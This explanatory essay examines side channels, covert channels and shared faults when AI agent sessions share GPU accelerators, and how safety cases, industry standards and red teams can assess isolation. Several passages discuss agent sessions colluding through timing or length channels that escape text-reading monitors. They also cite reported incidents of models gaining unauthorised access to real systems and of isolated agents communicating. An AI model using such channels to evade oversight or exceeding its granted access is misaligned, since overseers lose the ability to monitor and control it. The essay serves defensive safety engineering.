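The provider may not notice the attack either. Sun and Xiao considered whether a provider could recognise the bursts of requests that their attack needs. Some honest customers send batches of long documents and ask for one-token answers, to categorise them, for instance, and an attacker can hide its probe in a similar batch. A rule based on timing, length or account details would then block those customers as often as the attacker. Investigators may also have little to examine later, because cached text expires and some customers ask providers not to store their prompts.

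The absence of public reports is weak evidence that no timing attacks occurred, but stronger evidence that there were no failures of the kind people can see. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there were 50 timing attacks in a year and each had a 1% chance of becoming public. The probability that none would become public is 0.99^50, or about 61%. If each attack had a 50% chance of becoming public, the probability that even five attacks would all go unreported is about 3%.

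Corrupted answers can also go unnoticed. If an engine uses the wrong cache block or a leftover invalid number, the user may take the bad answer for an ordinary mistake by the model. Rounding differences between batches make these errors harder to investigate, because they can cause even a correct engine to answer a repeated request differently.

Timing attacks may still be rare in practice because a thief who can get a reseller's logs has the full text of every prompt and no reason to guess it piece by piece. If so, the lack of incidents doesn't show that accelerators isolate sessions well, and timing attacks could become more common if providers and resellers secured their logs.

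Audits avoid part of this problem because auditors create the conditions for a leak. A shared cache can produce a timing difference whether or not anyone exploits it. In the 2024 audit, each test of a chat model cost between $1.69 and $8.44, with 25 requests from the first account per measurement.

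## How safety cases argue that shared accelerators are safe

An operator who knows about these leaks and faults still has to decide whether they matter in its own service. Companies in several industries justify such decisions with a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) proposed that AI developers do the same, with the goal of keeping the probability of a catastrophe during a set period below a threshold, such as 0.1%.

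### Claims, evidence and defeaters

A safety case begins with a claim about the whole system and divides it into narrower claims until evidence can support each one. It also includes an argument for why the evidence is enough. For a shared KV cache, one narrow claim might be that a team cannot find out whether another team has sent a particular document. The argument might be that only a faster first token could reveal this, and the evidence might be 10,000 timed probes in which the first token took equally long for cached and uncached text.

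A defeater is a reason the claim might fail. A more sensitive test might find a time difference, which would make the claim false. The tester might have sent the probes to a server that never held the document, which would make the evidence worthless. Or the timings might be accurate but the argument based on them wrong. Sun and Xiao found a defeater of this last kind when they detected cache hits from the requests queued behind the probe.

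Safety case writers answer each defeater with evidence or record it as a remaining doubt. Clymer and colleagues also recommend that reviewers read a "risk case", an argument that the system is dangerous, alongside the safety case.

### How aviation analyses shared chips

Aircraft makers have to show that several programs can safely share one processor. European and US regulators publish joint guidance on this, AMC 20-193, for processors with two or more active cores. *Towards the Certification of Hybrid Architectures* (Lesage, Boniol and colleagues, 2024) examines how to extend this guidance to accelerators such as GPUs.

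Under the guidance, interference occurs when a program behaves differently alongside other programs than it does alone. The difference may be in timing, for example when two programs wait for the same memory, or in results, for example when one program changes a value that another reads. An interference channel is any property of the platform that may cause this. The developer has to:

1. List all the software on the chip and the resources that each program uses.
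2. Check that total demand never exceeds capacity.
3. Identify the interference channels and assess the effect of each.
4. Add safeguards against the channels that matter, and verify them.
5. Test the programs. A developer may test a program separately if the safeguards protect it from interference. Otherwise, the test must use the real hardware and all the other software in its final configuration.

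Lesage and colleagues find the channels by drawing the chip as a network of components and tracing each request's path through it. A component that requests from two programs pass through is a possible interference channel. On NVIDIA's Jetson AGX Xavier, for example, the CPU and GPU use the same memory controller, so each can delay the other. The diagram depends on the manufacturer's documentation, which may be incomplete or wrong, so developers also need stress tests.

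An operator of agents could trace a request in the same way, through the queue, the scheduler, the batch, the KV cache and the chip's memory. But the operator could not test a final configuration, because sessions start and end all the time and may contain any text. It would have to enforce limits, such as a maximum context length and a maximum number of sessions per batch, and test the service at those limits.

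### Freedom from interference in cars

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, defines "freedom from interference" as the absence of cascading failures, in which a fault in one component makes another fail and so violates a safety requirement. Independence is stricter because it also requires that no single event can make both components fail. Showing that an agent cannot disrupt its checker therefore does not show that the two are independent, since a power cut or a corrupted copy of the model could affect both.

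These standards cover faults that change what a program does or when it does it, but they do not cover secrecy. A tenant who probes the cache for another tenant's document leaves that tenant's answers unchanged, so a safety engineer would find nothing wrong with the victim's session.

Interference analysis can still help with secrecy, because a spy usually learns about the victim from changes in the spy's own timing. Any interference channel is therefore also a possible side channel. But the acceptable limit on interference is much lower for secrecy than for meeting deadlines. In the attack by Gu, Levine and colleagues on MIG, a slowdown too small to matter for most deadlines revealed the length of an answer.

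### What load tests have found

Martín, Flich and Hernández (2026), in *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems*, tested whether GPU partitions keep models from missing deadlines. They found the highest rate at which each of six image-recognition models could run without missing a deadline. They then ran each model at that rate while a second copy ran at increasing rates on the same GPU.

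With two MIG partitions on an A100, medium-sized models missed almost no deadlines. The largest models began to miss some when the workload in the other partition ran fast, so MIG did not isolate timing completely.

The researchers also tested a Jetson Orin Nano, a small board without MIG. They used NVIDIA's Green Contexts, which reserve processors for each program but do not divide the memory. Models of every size missed deadlines, probably because of the power supply. Two models together drew close to the board's 20-watt limit, and the GPU's clock speed dropped suddenly to about half its maximum. On a similar board with a 50-watt limit, with the clock fixed at the Nano's top speed, the missed deadlines almost disappeared.

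An analyst who listed only processors, caches and memory would have missed this channel. Data-centre GPUs also lower their clock speed to stay within a power limit, so a safety case for an agent service should include power.

*Architectural Isolation as a Timing Safety Primitive for Edge AI Medical Devices* (Swami, 2026) concerns a medical device that has to produce a result every 100 milliseconds. Swami ran an image-recognition model on a Jetson board's CPU while other programs kept the board busy.

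| Other work on the board | Average time | Time within which 99% of runs finished |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.5 ms | 18.6 ms |
| CPU 25% loaded | 33.4 ms | 111.4 ms |
| CPU 75% loaded | 73.7 ms | 122.1 ms |
| CPU, memory, wireless and disk together | 104.0 ms | 165.1 ms |

With the CPU only 25% loaded, the average run took a third of the time allowed, but more than 1% of runs exceeded the limit. A safety case that reported only average run times would not have shown this. An accuracy test would not have shown it either, because the model's outputs stayed within Swami's bounds under every load.

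When the same model ran on the board's GPU, it took about 10.6 milliseconds under every load. This suggests that separate hardware keeps timing stable, but the two versions also used different software and number formats, so the experiment cannot show how much of the difference came from the separation.

Swami also ran up to four other programs on the GPU and saw no slowdown, whereas Martín and colleagues saw many missed deadlines with two programs on a closely related board. This is probably because Swami's model needed the GPU for about 11 milliseconds in every 100, while Martín and colleagues ran theirs as fast as it could go. A successful test supports a claim only up to the load tested.

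### Isolation as a control argument for AI

Clymer and colleagues break an AI safety case into six steps. The developer describes the whole system and where it will run, specifies the unacceptable outcomes, and justifies assumptions about the setting. The developer then divides the system into subsystems and assesses the risk from each one alone, then from their interactions.

Shared accelerators complicate the division of an AI system into subsystems. Clymer and colleagues give, as one example of a subsystem, an agent combined with a classifier that monitors its outputs. If both run in one serving engine, a failure in that engine could affect both. The developer also cannot fully assess a subsystem alone if it shares an engine with another, supposedly separate subsystem. Aviation's rule on testing programs separately addresses the same difficulty.

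A safety case also needs evidence for its assumptions about the setting. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the models reached the internet because another company's test environment was misconfigured. Network isolation failed in these incidents, but the same kind of mistake could put an agent's sandbox on the GPU that serves the model.

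Clymer and colleagues list isolation among their examples of control arguments. In a control argument, the developer accepts that the AI might cause harm if unrestricted, and claims that restrictions prevent this harm. The developer has to assume that some models and users will follow the best strategy available to them. A red team, a group that plays the attacker, then looks for such strategies and tries to show that they fail.

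For a shared accelerator, the red team would therefore have to build two sessions that try to communicate, give them the same access as real agents, and measure how much information gets through. Watching ordinary agents and finding no hidden messages would not be enough.

Clymer and colleagues rate 16 safety arguments on how soon a developer could use them, how much confidence they could give, and how well they would work for very powerful systems. Monitoring, externalised reasoning and testbeds have the three highest overall ratings, and isolation is rated lower. An isolation argument is likely to weaken as models improve, because a more capable agent may find channels that the red team missed. Operators also have a reason to loosen isolation, since a capable agent is more useful with access to more tools and data.

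### What security standards require

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out draft requirements for AI companies that need protection from the most capable state attackers. The draft requires hardware that stops the host from reading protected data on the accelerator. It also puts the most sensitive models on isolated networks and uses hardware to limit how fast data can leave those networks, even if nobody notices the theft.

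The draft does not require sessions or tenants on one accelerator to be separated from each other. This is not a judgement that such sharing is safe, because the draft covers only measures that take years to prepare and supplements NIST SP 800-53, a US catalogue of security controls. That catalogue includes covert channel analysis, in which an organisation looks for covert channels and estimates their maximum bandwidth.

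A cap on the data rate protects large secrets much better than small ones. At 8,500 bits per second, the speed of the page-counter channel between MIG partitions, copying one terabyte of model weights would take about 30 years, while copying a 256-bit encryption key would take about 0.03 seconds. Thiergart and colleagues state that their cap works only if the protected model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave the network.

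*Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Security requirements for an Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform* (2026), from the European standards body ETSI, requires that each tenant's allocated accelerator resources be usable only by that tenant, and that no tenant exceed its quota. It recommends hardware isolation, such as allocating processors and memory exclusively to one party instead of time-sharing them.

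Read strictly, this rule would prevent an engine from batching different tenants' requests together, because the same processors work on the whole batch at once. But ETSI describes the platform's users as companies such as model providers and AI application providers. A provider could have its own accelerator, as the rule requires, and still mix requests from thousands of its customers in one engine. An auditor would need to know whether "tenant" means the provider or each of its customers.

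### What company risk reports argue

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) resembles a safety case for the company's AI systems as a whole. It rates the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models as "very low but not negligible". One supporting claim is that the model could not undermine the tests of its alignment, partly because it had limited opportunity for collusion. Anthropic also relies on internal monitoring and security controls.

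Shared accelerators could affect both parts of this argument. A covert channel between sessions would let them collude without leaving a message that a monitor could read. A monitor running in the same engine as the agent it watches could fail at the same time as the agent.

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. The August report relies heavily on the claim that models probably can't undermine oversight without leaving evidence. Anthropic argues that, for many kinds of harm, a misaligned model would probably make several attempts, that monitoring would catch at least one, and that staff would then intervene.

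A message sent through the timing or length of requests could escape monitors that read only text. But such a channel matters for this argument only if a model can find and use it. In the covert-channel experiments described earlier, researchers designed the sender and receiver, so the experiments did not test whether a model could do this.

Outside reviewers can test whether the evidence in such a report supports its claims. METR, an evaluation organisation, concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the February report did not adequately support the claim that the risk from automated R&D was very low. This does not show that the risk was high, since an inadequate argument can still have a true conclusion.

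### A worked case for an internal agent service

The following example uses an invented company and invented limits. The company runs up to 640 agent sessions at once on ten servers, each with one engine that handles up to 64 sessions. Most sessions write code for ordinary teams, and some check other sessions' work. Forty belong to a security team and use secret keys to sign software. The agents' tools run on separate machines.

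The main claim is that there is less than a 0.1% chance that sharing accelerators will expose a signing key or let dangerous code pass the checks over the next six months. The supporting claims cover the four properties from the first section: secrecy, correctness, speed and independence.

| Property | Channel | Safeguard | Test | Leftover risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Shared KV cache | A different secret salt for each team | Probe for another team's text, and time the probe and the requests behind it | Members of a team can probe each other |
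| Secrecy | Attack programs on the serving GPU | Tools run on separate machines | Try to start a GPU program from an agent's sandbox | Someone changes the configuration later |
| Secrecy | Engine errors that mix up sessions | Prompt security updates | Put a unique string in each session and search all other outputs | Errors that need a rare mix of requests |
| Correctness | Rounding that depends on the batch | Batch-invariant kernels for checking sessions | Run the same requests alone and in full batches | Other causes of dependence on the batch |
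| Correctness | Memory errors and faulty chips | Error-correcting memory | Regularly send every server questions with known answers | Faults between tests |
| Speed | Long prompts and large caches | Limits on tokens per step and on long sessions per batch | Run the heaviest permitted load for several hours | A power limit or a fault slows the chip |
| Independence | An engine fault affects an agent and its checker | Put the checker on another server | Stop one engine deliberately, then corrupt its answers | Both servers run the same model and software |
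| Independence | Signals through changes in load | Limit each session's request rate | Have two test agents try to exchange random bits | Slow signals |

The company can calculate some limits before it tests them. Suppose it promises that a session in decode will wait no more than 30 milliseconds for each token. In Chang and colleagues' test, a session running alone took 8.01 milliseconds per token, and each neighbour with a 128,000-token context added about 3.19 milliseconds. If each added neighbour has the same effect, six would give 8.01 + 6 × 3.19 = 27.2 milliseconds and seven would give 30.3, so the engine should admit at most six. The company then has to test this limit on its own hardware while new prompts arrive, and check the slowest 1% of tokens instead of the average.

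The acceptable leak rate depends on the secret's size and how long it stays useful. At 20 bits per second, the speed of the channel between separate GPUs, two cooperating programs would need 256 / 20 = 12.8 seconds to pass a 256-bit key. Both this channel and the much faster one between partitions require running programs on the GPU, which the company's agents cannot do, so the company would have to measure what agents can do through ordinary requests.

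If a red team could leak one bit per second, it would extract a 256-bit key in a little over four minutes. A typical coding session lasts much longer than that, so even a channel this slow would be unsafe. The red team's rate is also only a minimum, because someone else may find a better method, as happened with the bit-flip attacks.

A better safeguard is to keep the keys out of the sessions by having a separate signing service hold each key and return only signatures. No channel through the accelerator could then reveal a key, because the agent never received it. An agent could still ask the service to sign something harmful, so the service needs its own checks.

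### Two checkers with a shared fault

Suppose two sessions check the same code for errors, and each misses 5% of them. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the errors. But suppose a tenth of each session's misses have a cause that affects both, such as a corrupted weight in the model they share. Both then miss 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5% of the errors because of the shared cause, and another 0.045 × 0.045 = 0.20% by coincidence. The total is about 0.70%, almost three times the rate for independent misses.

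A third checker would hardly help if the shared cause affects it too. At least 0.5% of the errors would still get past all three, compared with 0.0125% if the checkers were independent.

Using separate accelerators removes only the causes of shared misses that come from the hardware or the engine. Two copies of one model may also overlook the same errors because they learned the same things in training. Suppose this explains nine tenths of the shared misses. Moving one checker to another server would reduce the 0.70% only to about 0.66%. Keeping both on the same server but using a different model for one of them would reduce it to about 0.30%, if the second model is equally accurate and has different blind spots.

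Martín and colleagues describe a similar choice. An ISO/IEC report on AI in safety systems proposes having several different neural networks examine the same input and vote. Running them at once often means buying two or three sets of hardware, so the researchers studied whether one GPU could run them side by side. Different networks are less likely to make the same mistakes, but on one GPU they share a power supply, driver and memory. For links between sites, the SL5 draft takes the more expensive approach and requires two encryption devices from different suppliers, one after the other.

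The company can estimate how often its checkers fail together by planting known errors in code. With 10,000 planted errors, it should expect both checkers to miss about 25 if they fail independently and about 70 in the example above. With 1,000, those numbers fall to two or three and about seven, and chance could easily hide the difference. Rare hardware faults probably would not occur during this test, so the company would learn little about them. To study those, it could corrupt some weights in a test copy of the model and see whether both checkers then approve bad code.

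### Accepting a leak, separating groups or dedicating hardware

The cheapest choice is to let sessions share an engine and accept a small, measured leak. This is reasonable within a team whose members can already read each other's files, because they would learn little from a leak, but it is harder to justify between teams. Sun and Xiao proved that any noticeable benefit from another tenant's cached text also leaks information, so a company that shares cached text between teams to save time has to accept some leakage.

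The company could instead separate sessions by trust level. The 600 ordinary sessions would still need ten servers, and the security team's 40 would need one more, so the hardware would cost about 10% more. Under the same policy, a company with one server, 60 ordinary sessions and four sensitive ones would need a second server, which would double its hardware cost. Separation by trust level therefore suits large services better than small ones.

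A checker and the agent it checks may need different servers even if they belong to the same team, so trust levels do not determine where checkers should run. When several servers are available, separating them takes little work because the company only has to change where it sends the requests.

Dedicated hardware gives the strongest separation. Giving every session its own server would take 640 servers instead of ten, and most would be idle most of the time. Dedicated servers for only the 40 sensitive sessions would bring the total to 50. That might be worthwhile if those sessions had to hold the keys, but the signing service protects the keys for far less money. Using separate GPUs within one server would still leave the channel through the server's main memory.

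For this company, the evidence favours one extra server for the security team, separate salts for the other teams, and checkers on different servers from the agents they check. If customers could run their own GPU programs, the case for dedicated hardware would be stronger, because the attacks with the best measured results would then apply.

### The objection that nobody can list every channel

A table of channels may prove little, because the dangerous channel could be one that nobody has thought of. Research supports this concern. NVIDIA designed MIG to separate partitions, but researchers later found signals in memory barriers and page counters. Martín and colleagues discovered the effect of the power limit only after their partitions had failed to protect deadlines.

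Unlisted channels can also add more risk than the listed ones. Suppose the company thinks there is a 2% chance that its list leaves out a serious channel, and a 10% chance that such a channel would expose a key within six months. The risk from unlisted channels is then 0.2%, twice the limit for the whole case, even if every safeguard in the table works perfectly.

The objection is weaker for accidental slowdowns, because a test with the heaviest permitted load measures the total delay from all the channels that the load uses, including unidentified ones. Martín and colleagues' test, for example, revealed missed deadlines before anyone knew the cause. Attackers, however, look for unusual requests that an ordinary load test would not include.

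Against attackers, the company needs safeguards that work even if it doesn't know which channel an attacker will use. Running sessions on separate servers rules out every channel between them inside a chip, including those through parts the manufacturer has not documented. Keeping keys out of sessions limits the damage from any leak. The SL5 draft's cap on outgoing data applies however a thief sends data across the capped connection.

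With such safeguards, the company can make the modest claim that it found no serious leak through the channels it tested and that an unknown leak would not expose a key. The figures of 2% and 10% are guesses, and the company should say so in the safety case. A reviewer who thinks they are too low can then see how much the conclusion depends on them.

### When to reopen the case

Clymer and colleagues limit a safety case to a fixed period of deployment, after which the developer needs a new assessment. They also recommend that auditors keep checking whether the case holds and withdraw approval if new evidence contradicts it. For shared accelerators, several changes should reopen the case before the period ends.

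A new chip can introduce a leak, as the H100 did with its memory barriers. A new scheduler can also introduce one, for example by favouring requests with more cached text.

Updates to the engine need attention even when they fix security flaws, because they may also change how the engine forms batches or labels cached text. Updates to other software can also affect these labels. For example, a new version of Python made vLLM's cache labels easier to forge.

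The company should also reopen the case if it changes how it uses the service. A mixture-of-experts model would make step times depend on the content of requests. Longer contexts would invalidate the limit of six long neighbours. Letting agents run GPU programs on the serving machines would remove the safeguard that rules out most of the laboratory attacks.

The company should check the affected claims when new evidence appears, just as it should when the configuration changes. This evidence includes published attacks, security advisories, unexplained delays, and discoveries about other shared services, such as the finding by Wijk and colleagues that supposedly isolated agents had communicated.

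Engines change too often for the company to repeat the whole analysis after every software update. It could instead run the tests in the table automatically before each update and call in the red team when a result changes or a new feature lets sessions share something else. The tests would catch the return of a known problem, but someone would still have to read the list of changes and look for new channels.
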